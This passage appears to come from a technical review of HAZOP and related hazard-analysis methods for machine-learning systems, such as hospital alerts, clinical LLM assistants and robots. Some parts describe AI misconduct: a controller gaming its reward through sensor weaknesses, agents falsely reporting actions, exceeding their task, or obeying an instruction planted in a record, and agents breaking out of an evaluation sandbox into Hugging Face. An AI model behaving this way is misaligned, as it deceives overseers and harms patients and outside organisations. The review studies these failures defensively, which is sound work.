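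The data had more than 42,000 rows and 14,000 types of clinical record, far too many to study individually, so the researchers reduced these to 20 features. They published six worksheet rows for the most influential feature, body mass index (BMI). Under the guideword NO, for example, an ethnic group with a higher genetic risk is missing from the data. Under PART OF, some records have no BMI, so the developers fill the gaps with estimates from another learned model. Their clinical expert noted that a missing BMI can be a warning, because the patient may have missed an appointment through illness. Replacing it with an estimate could remove that warning.

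All six rows list the clinician's discussion with the patient as a safeguard. This is reasonable for each row, but one rushed appointment could remove that safeguard from all six. The rows also stop at the quality of the prediction, so the study doesn't cover how a clinician might misread or ignore the prediction.

*A Framework for Assurance of Medication Safety using Machine Learning* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021) applies SHARD to the steps from prescribing to giving beta-blockers, a type of heart drug, after chest surgery. The researchers used machine learning to compare their predictions with the records of 7,202 hospital encounters, not to give advice.

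The safety analysis predicted that nurses might withhold the drug if a patient's blood pressure was low. The records suggested that they might also withhold it from patients with normal blood pressure who had an epidural, perhaps because they expected the combination to lower it. This is only a statistical link, but the team can ask the nurses about it. The team at the fictional hospital could similarly compare the responses it imagined with those in the alert log.

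Some related work uses methods other than HAZOP. *A framework for synthesis of safety justification for digitally enabled healthcare services* applies guidewords to an emergency department, but presents its deviation analysis as an alternative to HAZOP. It uses guidewords as loose prompts, partly because hospitals often don't document their services precisely enough for a stricter study. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* uses a system-theoretic approach.

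Outside medicine, *A Human Centric Design Approach for Future Human-AI Teams in Aviation* describes a six-step human-factors process for tools that support people such as air traffic controllers and pilots in an emergency. A HAZOP team could use the same three nodes for these tools. For a pilot, the nodes would be the cockpit display, the choice of airport and the change of course.

### A ward alert

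Suppose the fictional hospital's model screens 1,000 patients a day, 2% of whom are deteriorating. Its *sensitivity*, the share of deteriorating patients for whom it raises an alert, is 80%. Its *specificity*, the share of other patients for whom it raises no alert, is 90%.

| | Deteriorating | Not deteriorating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| No alert | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

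Only about one alert in seven is true, because there are so many more patients who could trigger a false one. Four worksheet rows might read:

| Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Safeguards | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NO ALERT for a deteriorating patient | Unusual symptoms keep the score below the threshold | Treatment starts late, and the patient may die; this can happen to four patients a day | Nurses' routine rounds | Keep the rounds as frequent as before; review every unplanned move to intensive care that had no alert |
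| MORE ALERTS than deteriorating patients | The threshold is low; other conditions look similar | Nurses make 98 unnecessary checks a day and have less time for other patients | None | Record the share of alerts that staff act on in each ward |
| LATE: blood results arrive six hours old | The laboratory sends results in batches | The model misses a recent decline, and treatment starts late | Current pulse and temperature readings | Show the age of the results; mark the score as incomplete if they are more than two hours old |
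| OTHER THAN: right score, wrong patient | Two patients swap beds, but the display goes by bed number | One patient gets an unnecessary check, and the one who needs it gets none | Nurse examines the patient before anyone starts treatment | Link the display to the patient's identity number; if an alert doesn't fit the patient, find out whose it is |

At five minutes each, the 98 unnecessary checks take more than eight hours of nursing time a day. Stale blood results can cause more of these checks, because the model may raise an alert about a problem that doctors have already treated.

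In the last row, the safeguard protects only one of the two patients. A nurse who examines the wrong patient will probably find no problem and dismiss the alert, leaving the other patient without help. The team should therefore trace the consequences for both patients.

### The same model at a new hospital

Suppose a second hospital of the same size installs the model. Its patients and equipment are different, and the model's sensitivity falls to 60% while its specificity stays at 90%.

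| Each day | First hospital | New hospital |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 16 | 12 |
| Missed patients | 4 | 8 |
| False alerts | 98 | 98 |
| All alerts | 114 | 110 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 14% | 11% |

The number of missed patients doubles, but the total number of alerts falls by only four, so staff would probably not notice a difference. In the worksheet, the count of false alerts stays the same, but the NO ALERT row needs a new cause (unfamiliar patients or equipment), and nurses now have to catch eight patients a day on their rounds.

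The new hospital could detect the problem by running the model for ten days without showing anyone its alerts. If 200 patients deteriorate in that time, the model should raise alerts for about 160 of them but will do so for only about 120. The hospital also has to follow up the patients without alerts to find the other 80.

Real tools can perform worse than this. According to the review *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, independent validation of the widely used Epic Sepsis Model found a sensitivity of 33%, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. With that sensitivity, the ward alert would miss about 13 of the 20 deteriorating patients each day.

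### When staff stop responding

The four rows omit what may be the largest danger, which is that nurses may begin to ignore alerts after weeks in which six out of seven are false. If they act on only half of the alerts, true and false alike, they will respond to eight of the first hospital's 16 true alerts. The model also misses four patients, so 12 of the 20 deteriorating patients then get no help from the tool.

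The accumulated effect of MORE ALERTS at the output node can cause NO RESPONSE at the decision node, where staff ignore even correct alerts. This link doesn't appear in any single row, because the ignored alerts are correct, on time and attached to the right patient. A team that considers one false alert at a time will record only a few wasted minutes. To find the link, it has to ask whether a deviation, repeated for weeks, would change how staff treat the next correct output. If so, "staff lose trust in the alerts" belongs under both the consequences of MORE ALERTS and the causes of NO RESPONSE.

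Some evidence suggests that clinicians' responses to alerts matter. The same review describes a study of another sepsis alert, TREWS, that covered more than 590,000 patient encounters. The hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they did not. The two groups of patients may have differed in other ways, so the response may not explain the whole difference.

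The best action can also depend on how the rows are connected. A team looking only at NO ALERT would lower the threshold to catch the four missed patients. The figures below are invented, including the share of alerts that staff act on.

| Threshold | True alerts | False alerts | Share acted on | Deteriorating patients who get a response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 18 | 196 | 30% | About 5 |
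| Current | 16 | 98 | 50% | 8 |
| Higher | 14 | 29 | 80% | About 11 |

Here, the higher threshold misses two more patients than the current one but gets help to about three more. It remains the better choice as long as staff act on more than 57% of its alerts. At 57%, about eight of the 14 patients it flags would get help, the same number as under the current threshold. The hospital can't calculate the share of alerts staff act on from the model's test results, so it has to measure it on the wards.

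## What guidewords miss in learned models

The ward alert suits a HAZOP fairly well because the hospital can define deterioration and check afterwards which patients deteriorated. Developers often choose machine learning for jobs that nobody can define so precisely, which is a problem for HAZOP because it measures every deviation against an intent.

### Nobody wrote the specification

*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) examines the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles, which assumes that developers specify each component's behaviour completely, then check each stage of the work against that specification. A training set can't serve as a complete specification because it contains only some of the possible inputs. Salay and colleagues also suggest that perception is "inherently unspecifiable". Nobody can list the exact conditions that make something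 a pedestrian, since such categories depend partly on examples, and this is largely why developers train a model instead of writing rules.

Salay and colleagues still see a use for specifications. The requirement "identify pedestrians" is abstract, but developers can trace it to the hazard of hitting one. They can also specify what the training data must contain, and they can write partial specifications, such as that a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall. A program can then reject any detection taller than that.

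This gives a HAZOP team a definite basis for its analysis, but the height rule can expose only phantom pedestrians, not missed ones, because a miss produces no output to check. A rule that pedestrians can't vanish between two frames would catch some misses, but only of people the detector had already found.

A more general reply is to state the intent for a range of conditions. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) keeps hazard analysis as the first of eight steps in a safety assessment, but changes how developers specify learned components. They first catalogue scenarios, such as turning right across a pedestrian crossing, along with the weather and any parked vehicles. They then decide how accurate each component must be, how much training data it needs and how that data must vary. The carmaker might write, "On a dry day, detect at least 99%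 of pedestrians within 40 metres by the third frame," and a team can apply LESS and LATE to that requirement.

A detector that misses one pedestrian in a hundred can still meet this intent, even though a miss may kill someone. The team therefore also needs an intent for the whole car, such as "do not hit pedestrians", so it can treat each dangerous miss as a deviation.

The National Academies want the catalogue to be exhaustive. This seems too optimistic, because they also expect that cars will encounter unfamiliar objects even in the conditions their developers planned for.

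### Deviations that matter only together

A HAZOP normally considers one deviation at a time. The hospital's worksheet had 384 cells, which make

384 × 383 / 2 = 73,536 pairs.

At five minutes each, the pairs would take about 6,100 hours to review. There are also more than nine million groups of three. Striking out cells in advance doesn't solve the problem, because the 154 that remained still make 11,781 pairs.

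Deviations that look harmless individually can cause a failure when combined. A detector might work in rain, in darkness or with a dirty windscreen, but fail when all three occur together.

*Combinatorial testing* saves work by making each test cover several pairs. Those three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough to include every pair of settings:

| Test | Weather | Light | Windscreen |
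|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dry | Day | Clean |
| 2 | Dry | Night | Dirty |
| 3 | Rain | Day | Dirty |
| 4 | Rain | Night | Clean |

The saving grows quickly as conditions are added. Ten conditions with two settings each have 1,024 combinations, but six well-chosen tests can cover every pair. Covering every pair can still miss combinations of three, such as a rainy night with a dirty windscreen, which the table doesn't include. For a learned model, each test also needs many pictures, because a detector may succeed on one rainy night and fail on the next.

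Sharifi and colleagues instead searched for hazard boundaries by exploring combinations in a simulator. Each trial combined seven features of the driving scenario with 11 numbers for each of two obstacles that the detector might report, for a total of 29 dimensions. They gave each search method about 1,300 simulations of roughly five minutes each and repeated the experiment ten times. The table shows the average number of distinct combinations that each method found near the boundary between safe and unsafe driving. A smaller distance means the share of unsafe cases nearby was closer to the 10% that defined the boundary.

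| Maximum distance from the boundary | Random search | Standard genetic algorithm | Sharifi and colleagues' search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 19 | 94 | 315 |
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 67 | 167 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 37 | 40 |
| 0.03 | 0 | 12 | 0 |

Random search found almost nothing close to the boundary, so a team that tries a few combinations by instinct will probably do no better. The new search was much better at mapping the boundary roughly, but the standard algorithm did better at a distance of 0.03. No method found anything within 0.01 of the boundary.

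A HAZOP worksheet is a good source of dimensions for such a search. But because the search uses made-up detector outputs, it may find dangerous combinations that a real detector would never produce.

### Asking a network for a cause

When a network misses a pedestrian, the team may have nothing specific to write in the causes column, because the mistake came from a calculation spread across all the network's layers.

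Even if researchers find a group of units that seems responsible, the finding may not hold after retraining. Salay and colleagues explain that training on slightly different data can change a network's internal structure arbitrarily, and that even training on the same data can produce a different structure.

Qi and colleagues list these causes for a wrong estimate of future reward in their learned emergency brake: poor generalisation, rare rewards during training and the difficulty of balancing new actions against familiar ones. "Poor generalisation" means that the model does badly on new data, which almost restates the problem. The remedies, such as more varied training data, are sensible but apply to nearly any model of this kind.

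One response is to leave the model's internals out of the analysis. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) treats them as a separate research area and looks for causes in the system around the model. Salay and colleagues similarly argue that any training fault results in an incorrect output for some input, so engineers can analyse its effects as they would for ordinary software.

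That works only if the system around the model has parts to study. If one network turns camera images directly into steering commands, there is no flow from a detector to a planner, and the team loses its most useful nodes. Salay and colleagues recommend that the standard not encourage such designs.

The other reply is to ask what change would prevent the deviation, then try it. Suppose the carmaker suspects that its detector overlooks wheelchair users because of missing labels. It trains five models on the old labels and five on corrected ones. If, to use invented figures, the first group misses 26% to 33% of wheelchair users and the second misses 11% to 15%, the missing labels were probably a cause, though not the only one. Training only one model of each kind would give weaker evidence, because two models can differ even when their data is identical. Ten training runs is a lot for one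 worksheet row, so a team would have to save this for deviations that could seriously hurt someone.

### Cues that nobody notices

The National Academies describe a system meant to distinguish bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background as critical evidence of a bear. This is *shortcut learning*, in which a model uses a cue that happens to accompany the right answer.

They give no error rates for that system, but invented ones show how a model can score well while relying on a shortcut. Suppose 95% of the bear pictures contain snow and 95% of the dog pictures do not. A model that labels every picture with snow "bear" and every other picture "dog" will get 95% of them right, including those in a test set from the same source, but it will get every bear on grass wrong. If testers replace snow with grass and grass with snow, its score falls to 5%.

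The guideword AS WELL AS could have helped here. Applied to the label "bear", it should lead the team to ask what else usually appears in the picture. Asking this takes little effort and is worth doing for every class. But the team will identify only cues that somebody in the room can name, and a slight tint from one type of camera might not occur to anyone.

The National Academies therefore recommend tests that change backgrounds or randomly alter irrelevant inputs, and tools that show which parts of an image led to the answer. To change a background, testers only have to decide that it should be irrelevant, which is much easier than thinking of snow in advance.

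Learned controllers can also find shortcuts. Salay and colleagues imagine a car that loses reward for driving too close to others and learns to exploit weaknesses in its sensors, so that it no longer detects how close it is. A team that applied the guideword LESS to the recorded distances would find nothing wrong.

A team also can't safely leave all of this to a monitor that looks for unfamiliar inputs. According to the National Academies, deep-learning systems are "lazy" in that they represent only the features needed for their training task. The monitor may therefore treat a new kind of object as familiar if it differs only in other features. Developers have to assume that the training data varied in every important respect, and they can't check this before deployment.

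### Whose guidewords?

A team chooses its own guidewords, so its findings depend partly on that choice. A full worksheet doesn't prove the team has found everything. STPA seems less affected by this problem because it gives analysts four fixed ways a control action can be unsafe.

A fixed list of guidewords removes one choice, but analysts still have many others to make. *From Silos to Systems* (2024), which applies STPA to several AI systems, describes the interpretation needed at each step, such as deciding what counts as a loss and where the system ends. *Beyond the ML Model* (2023) applies STPA and FMEA to the development of image generators, and warns that different starting assumptions would change the failures and hazards identified.

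The National Academies suggest checking requirements by having several teams write them independently and treating good agreement as a sign that they are valid. A HAZOP leader could do the same with guidewords. Disagreement would be especially useful because the leader would then know where to look. Agreement is harder to interpret, since people with the same training may overlook the same things. Caseley and colleagues' estimate from two contractors' hazard lists has this weakness.

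### Comparisons with other methods

We know of no controlled study that has run the obvious test, which is to have several teams analyze the same learned system with HAZOP, STPA or FMEA and count the hazards each team finds and misses. The closest studies either lack counts or concern other systems.

Heikkilä, Malm and colleagues (2023), in *Hazard Analysis of an Autonomous Container Handling System*, compared HAZOP and STPA on a design for driverless vehicles that share a port's roads with trucks and pedestrians. Two researchers used HAZOP and three others used STPA, for about the same amount of time. The two groups found mostly similar scenarios, many of them about late or out-of-order commands. HAZOP allows extra guidewords, but the team didn't identify any specific to autonomy.

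STPA was more helpful for systems that are dangerous even when they work as designed, because HAZOP assumes that the intended function is safe. STPA also made analysts record the context of each scenario, but it required a much deeper understanding of the method. Qi and colleagues also consider HAZOP easier to conduct and explain. Heikkilä and colleagues based their judgements on the participants' experience and did not report how many hazards each team found. Their analysis also focused more on traffic and control commands than on the behaviour of a learned model.

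*Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods* (Zio, 2022) used automatic emergency braking as its example, which is closer to the subject, but it compared the methods using a theory of how people come to accept and use technology. Its results can help a company choose a method its engineers will use, but they don't show which method finds more hazards.

*A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) describes a 2022 study of a fertiliser plant in which an expert HAZOP team produced 436 actions but missed the need to cut off a gas supply when one part of the plant shut down. This omission contributed to a hydrogen fire. An STPA team that knew nothing about the fire later identified the problem, with less than half as many people and less than half the time.

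This is good evidence that STPA can find things that a competent HAZOP misses, but weak evidence of how often that happens. The researchers compared the methods on a plant where the HAZOP had already missed something important. If the HAZOP had prevented the fire, there would have been no incident to study. A fairer comparison would also count the hazards that HAZOP found and STPA missed.

Leveson, who created STPA, acknowledges that there have been very few scientific comparisons and complains that many of them test HAZOP experts against STPA beginners. The *STPA Handbook*, however, claims that in every evaluation, STPA found all the causal scenarios that older methods found and many more. Heikkilä and colleagues point out that it gives no direct references for this claim.

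### A looser "what if" session

A team that can't state an intent for each node could use the Structured What-If Checklist Technique, or SWIFT, which began in the chemical industry as a quicker alternative to HAZOP. The UK Ministry of Defence's *SWIFT* guidance recommends a team of four to eight people, who examine a whole system or a large part of it. They work through categories such as human error, measurement error and emergencies. In each category, they first think of their own "what if" questions and turn to a checklist only when they run out, so that it doesn't limit their ideas.

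The log has columns for the question, its consequences, existing safeguards and recommendations. It has no separate column for causes, which suits a learned model whose mistakes nobody can explain. One question can also cover several nodes or combine several problems, as in these illustrative rows from the hospital.

| What if | Consequences | Existing safeguards | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
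| Alerts lead to early treatment, and the hospital later retrains the model on those patients' records? | The labels say that the patients never got worse, so the new model may treat their early symptoms as harmless | None | Record which patients received treatment because of an alert, and review their labels before retraining |
| The network fails on a night when the ward is short of nurses? | No alerts arrive, and nurses visit patients less often | Routine rounds, which depend on the same nurses | Call in another nurse whenever the alert system is down |

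A node-by-node study could easily miss the problem in the first row. The nurses responded well, the labellers followed their rule and the pipeline delivered the right records, but the current model's success could still make the next one worse.

SWIFT depends even more than HAZOP on the people in the room. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that reviewers have no formal structure for finding oversights. In a HAZOP, a reviewer can see that nobody applied LATE to the blood results, but a SWIFT log doesn't show which questions nobody asked. The Ministry also considers the technique especially suitable for simple failures. For very complex systems or severe consequences, it suggests using smaller sections or doing a HAZOP of the parts concerned.

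The hospital could therefore hold a SWIFT session on the whole ward while the design is still rough. It could then use HAZOP for steps such as labelling and data delivery, where a mistake could be serious and someone can say exactly what should happen.

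## Generative models and agents

A *generative model* produces new text, pictures or other material, whereas a classifier picks from a fixed set of answers. An *agent* is a system in which a generative model takes actions, choosing each one based on the results so far. It acts through *tool calls*, which are structured commands that another program carries out, such as "order a blood test for patient 4172".

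Suppose the fictional hospital installs an assistant built on a large language model. A doctor types a request, a search program finds documents in the patient's record, and the model summarizes them. The doctor can also ask the assistant to order tests. A HAZOP team could start with four nodes.

| Node | Design intent | Example of a deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Tell the model which patient to summarise, for what purpose and under what rules | PART OF: the doctor doesn't mention that she is about to prescribe an antibiotic |
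| Retrieved documents | Supply everything in this patient's record that bears on the request | LESS: the search covers only the last two years |
| Summary | Give the doctor what she needs from the documents, and nothing they don't support | REVERSE: "no sign of cancer" becomes "signs of cancer" |
| Tool call | Order the test the doctor asked for, once, for the right patient | MORE: the assistant orders the test twice |

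### Four guidewords on a summary

Much of the method still works here. These illustrative rows cover the summary and the documents behind it.

| Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Safeguards | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NO ALLERGY in the summary | The search misses an old letter, or the model leaves the allergy out | Doctor prescribes penicillin, and the patient has a severe reaction | Pharmacy checks the allergy list | Show the allergy list beside every summary, copied directly from the record; search old letters for allergies missing from it |
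| AS WELL AS: the summary includes diabetes, which no document mentions | The model adds a plausible detail | Patient gets unnecessary tests or the wrong drug | Doctor may know the patient | Link each diagnosis and drug to its source; flag any without one |
| PART OF: "stopped blood thinner before surgery", without "restart after two days" | The model shortens the sentence | Nobody restarts the drug, and the patient has a stroke | Ward drug round | Treat a drug's name, dose, start and stop as one item that the model may not split |
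| OTHER THAN: another patient's record | The search uses names, and two patients share one | Doctor treats one patient for the other's illness | Name at the top of the screen, which matches | Search by identity number, and reject any document with a different one |

The pharmacy's check depends on the allergy list, so it will not catch an allergy mentioned only in the old letter.

Keeping retrieval and summary as separate nodes also helps the team decide what to fix. Suppose the hospital tests the assistant on 200 patients with known allergies and 12 summaries omit the allergy. If the relevant document never reached the model in nine of those cases, a better model could correct at most three.

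The guideword NO takes some preparation because a summary should leave most things out. An omission is a deviation only if someone has decided that the fact must appear, so the team needs a list of required facts, perhaps starting with allergies, current drugs and any decision not to resuscitate. AS WELL AS is easier to apply because a checker can look in the documents for a sentence that supports each claim in the summary.

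Other researchers have studied these errors without guidewords. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown et al., 2025) proposes a way to classify errors in medical summaries. *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI* (Bednarczyk, Zaghir et al., 2026) adapts FMECA, a form of FMEA that also ranks failures by importance, and notes that structured methods for assessing these risks remain limited.

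### When OTHER THAN covers almost everything

A classifier that misclassifies a red traffic light can output only one of a few other classes. A generative model with a vocabulary of 10,000 words can produce 10⁴⁰⁰ different strings of 100 words. Most are gibberish, but many would make good summaries, and two doctors who summarised the same notes well might not share a single sentence. A summary OTHER THAN the expected one may therefore be good, and the guideword does not help the team decide which differences to discuss.

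OTHER THAN regains some of its usefulness if the team applies it to particular facts, such as the drug, dose, date or side of the body. The team could still miss a summary in which every fact is right but the emphasis is wrong. For example, the model might describe the patient's anxiety at length and mention new chest pain only in the last line. The team could make emphasis a parameter and apply LESS to it, but someone would have to decide how much emphasis chest pain deserves.

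Whether an omission from a generated patient summary counts as a deviation depends on who requested it. Leaving out past reactions to anaesthetics is a deviation if the summary is for an anaesthetist, but sensible if it is for a physiotherapist, who needs to know how far the patient can walk. Perception models already lack a full specification, and with generative models the intent also changes with each request.

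Guiochet warns that HAZOP results are questionable when the boundary of a study is too vast or poorly defined, or when there are too many or too few guidewords. An assistant that accepts any request has such a boundary. The hospital could replace the text box with a few fixed choices, such as "before surgery" and "before discharge", and write an intent and a list of essential facts for each. This would make the study manageable, but doctors could no longer ask unusual questions, and the hospital may have bought the assistant for that purpose.

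### Robots that take open-ended instructions

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *ARGOS* that hazard analysis over a fixed list of functions fails for household robots that take instructions in ordinary language. They criticize HARA, the risk assessment used for cars, in which engineers list the risks of functions such as "navigate" and "lift". An owner can ask a household robot for almost anything, and each task may involve a different mix of people, objects and rooms, so nobody can list all the combinations. HAZOP needs a stated intent for each node, so it faces much the same difficulty.

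The argument is strong for tasks but weaker for machinery. A robot has a fixed arm, gripper and wheels, so a team can apply the guideword MORE to the gripper's force whatever the owner asks the robot to do. Checking parts this way misses harm from a combination of things that each work properly.

ARGOS replaces the list of functions with a list of properties. It works as follows:

1. A program picks out the important terms in an instruction, such as "child" and "deliver" in "Deliver hot soup while a child is playing".
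2. It matches them to definitions that experts have written. A child, for instance, is 80 to 120 cm tall and can accelerate sideways at more than 2 m/s² within 0.3 seconds.
3. A language model describes an accident caused by the interaction of these properties, using up to three at a time.
4. The model writes a safety requirement that takes account of the robot's physical limits and of standards such as ISO 13482, which covers personal care robots.

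In the soup example, the child runs in front of the robot, which stops so hard that the soup spills and scalds the child. An ordinary rule to stop immediately would cause this accident, so ARGOS limits how hard the robot may brake when it carries something hot. A team would also need to limit the robot's speed. At 1 m/s, a robot that brakes at 2 m/s² stops in 25 cm, but one that brakes at 0.5 m/s² needs 1 metre.

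Chen and colleagues started with 48 situations and generated 365 hazard scenarios. They compared ARGOS with a plain prompt and with a prompt that told the model to reason step by step about the physics. Three people scored a sample of 108 scenarios without knowing which method had produced each one. Another language model also scored the sample. The table shows the average scores out of 10 for finding rare or hidden hazards.

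| Method | Language model's score | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 6.24 | 6.43 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 6.66 | 5.29 |
| ARGOS | 8.56 | 7.26 |

ARGOS scored highest on both measures, but the human reviewers, whose scores varied widely, rated it less than one point above the plain prompt. They disliked the repetition in the step-by-step answers, one of which described the risk of slipping six times.

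In a separate test of the safety requirements, a language model gave ARGOS an overall score of 7.97, compared with 7.38 for the plain prompt. ARGOS scored 7.85 without the standards and 7.28 with the standards but without the properties. The properties therefore seem to account for nearly all the improvement.

These scores measure the quality of ARGOS's output, not how many hazards it missed. Chen and colleagues also compared it only with other ways of prompting a model, so the study doesn't show whether it would do better than a human team. ARGOS still depends on a list written by experts. Its prompt forbids the model to introduce any object or condition that the instruction neither mentions nor requires, so it would miss a hazard such as a dog asleep in the hallway unless the instruction mentioned it.

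The idea could still help the hospital. The team could list properties of requests, such as "the doctor will choose a dose" and "a test result is pending", and study them in pairs, much as Czarnecki's catalogue combines ordinary road objects with troublesome adjectives. In a case with both of these properties, the assistant might summarise the record an hour before a kidney result arrives, and the doctor might prescribe a dose that the patient's kidneys can't handle.

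### HAZOP for language-model systems

Some research on HAZOP and language models, such as the trial by Fulford and colleagues, uses the model to assist the team. Little published work applies guidewords to a language-model system, and nobody appears to have reported a full HAZOP of one.

Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, catalogue more than 100 strategies from nuclear engineering and other fields. The paper lists HAZOP among the formal workflows, as a way to prompt analysts to think of what could go wrong, but doesn't work through an example. Risk is usually calculated by multiplying the frequency of each possible event by its consequences and adding up the results. They argue that this is impractical for LLMs because nobody can list all the events or estimate how often they will happen, so they recommend methods that need no probabilities.

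This is a fair reason to prefer HAZOP to a numerical risk assessment, but HAZOP avoids only part of the problem. The team still needs a list of nodes with an intent for each, even though it doesn't need a complete list of events.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more specific use. In its hypothetical example, a company that makes robots to work alongside people wants a language-model agent to write some of the robots' code. Before approving this, the person responsible would have to show that they understand the safety case, the structured argument that the system is safe enough.

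In one test, the decision-maker spends 90 minutes, without help from AI, looking for unrecorded reasons to doubt the safety case. They apply six guidewords to the description of the system: NO, PARTIAL, WRONG LEVEL, DEFERRED, ASSUMED and AS-IF. To pass, they must find at least two reasons that an expert considers new and credible. For example, ASSUMED might lead them to ask whether human reviewers will check code as carefully when the agent produces ten times as much of it.

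Barrett and colleagues have not yet tried the test on anyone. Because the test examines a person's understanding, even a good result would not show that the six words find most of an agent's failures. In a sample statement by the decision-maker, the paper describes those failures as "non-enumerable" and proposes to limit the severity of harm by giving the robots physical protections that work regardless of why the code is wrong.

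Chambers (2025), in *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems*, a presentation funded by the UK's workplace safety regulator, adds the guidewords MISINTERPRETATION, OVERCONFIDENCE and DRIFT. In the example of a factory vehicle that uses cameras and laser sensors, MISINTERPRETATION prompts analysts to consider that the vehicle might mistake a shiny floor for open space. Chambers claims only that the approach could help with "simple AI based systems".

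Some of these words would suit the patient-notes assistant. MISINTERPRETATION should prompt a team to consider abbreviations, since "MS" can mean multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis, a heart condition. DRIFT could prompt the team to ask what happens when the supplier updates the model. OVERCONFIDENCE adds less, because MORE CONFIDENCE already covers it. The worksheet also uses GENERALISATION FAILURE, but this is a diagnosis, and a team that writes it down may stop looking for a more specific cause.

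### Tool calls and chains of actions

A tool call is much easier to study than a summary because it specifies an action and a patient and happens at a definite time, so a program can compare it with the doctor's request. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) tests agents for several failures that fit the guidewords, though the pairings of failures with guidewords and the hospital examples here are illustrative.

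| Guideword | Failure | Example from the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| NO REPORT | The agent stops without reporting back | The doctor assumes the test is on order |
| NO ACTION | The agent claims an action it never took | The assistant reports "test ordered", but the laboratory receives nothing |
| AS WELL AS | The agent tries to change something outside its task | The assistant orders the test and also edits the drug chart |
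| OTHER THAN | The agent follows an instruction planted in a record | Text in a scanned letter tells the assistant to send the notes elsewhere |

In these tests, an attempt to write to an unauthorised app counts as a failure even if the app blocks it. A HAZOP team should record blocked attempts too, because the next one may reach a system that doesn't block it.

The team can sort causes into three categories from *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025): the agent performs badly, someone manipulates it, or a tool malfunctions. An unwanted change to the drug chart could come from a wrong guess about what the doctor wants, an instruction hidden in a letter, or an order form that stops conflicting drugs by default. If the hospital lets neither the assistant nor the order form edit the chart, none of these causes can lead to the change.

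Chains of calls are harder because an assistant with ten tools can make a million different six-call sequences. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) points out that interactions between components can create a hazard even when no single component has failed. For instance, the assistant might correctly send a summary to the family doctor, then correctly add a late test result to the hospital's copy, leaving the family doctor with the old version.

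The team can draw the most common chains and apply BEFORE and AFTER to their steps, as Guiochet's analysts did with messages between people and robots. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) takes a related approach to test design. It breaks down an agent's possible sequences of tool calls before generating tests, and compares this with asking a language model to list failures in one step. But an agent can also choose a sequence that the team didn't draw.

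### The Hugging Face break-in

During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Barrett and colleagues treat the incident as evidence that AI systems may break out of a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain them.

In HAZOP terms, the deviation is ACTIONS AS WELL AS THOSE AUTHORISED. An illustrative row, written as if before the evaluation, might read:

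| Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Safeguards | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACTIONS AS WELL AS THOSE AUTHORISED | The agents look outside the test for ways to improve their scores | They break into another organisation's systems and expose or damage its data | Isolation of the test; monitoring | Have independent experts test the isolation; stop the evaluation automatically if any agent gets out |

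A careful team would probably have considered this credible. The evaluation concerned agents with hacking skills, so what would happen if they attacked the wrong target is an obvious question. Barrett and colleagues similarly regard the incident as more a security engineering problem than a new conceptual one.

If a team had dismissed the deviation, the most likely reason would have been that the agents were isolated. Lihou warns against this mistake by telling teams to work out consequences as though the design had no protection. Isolation belongs in the safeguards column, where the team has to ask how it could fail.

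A team might also have believed that the agents lacked the necessary ability. Google DeepMind made this kind of argument in a 2025 safety case, claiming that its model had too little stealth and situational awareness to cause severe harm through scheming. Barrett and colleagues cite the Hugging Face incident as a sign that such arguments will probably no longer work for the most capable systems.

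Cooperation between agents would be harder to foresee. If an evaluation ran many agents at once, each meant to work alone, the drawing would show no connection between them, and the team would have no flow to apply a guideword to. The team would probably consider one agent acting outside the test and a monitor stopping it. To consider several agents working together, someone would have to treat the isolation itself as a node and apply AS WELL AS to its permitted connections.

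A deviation is also easier to call credible after it has happened. A future team can consult *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of 487 records that classifies incidents partly by whether an agent acted outside its authorised scope. That category also includes agents operated by attackers, so the team would have to read the individual records to tell these cases apart. The registry warns that its counts do not estimate how common each kind of failure is, so they can't be used as probabilities in a fault tree. The team can still cite the records when a designer insists that something "can't happen".

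ACTIONS AS WELL AS THOSE AUTHORISED is almost as broad as OTHER THAN applied to a summary, since it covers everything an agent shouldn't do. It is more useful because one safeguard can stop many of those actions at once, whereas no single safeguard stops every kind of misleading summary. For example, an effective barrier around an evaluation stops the agents from reaching Hugging Face or anyone else outside it. The barrier is harder to build when the agent needs outside access to do its job. The hospital's assistant has to reach the laboratory's ordering system, so the team must decide which orders it may place there and check that the system refuses all others.
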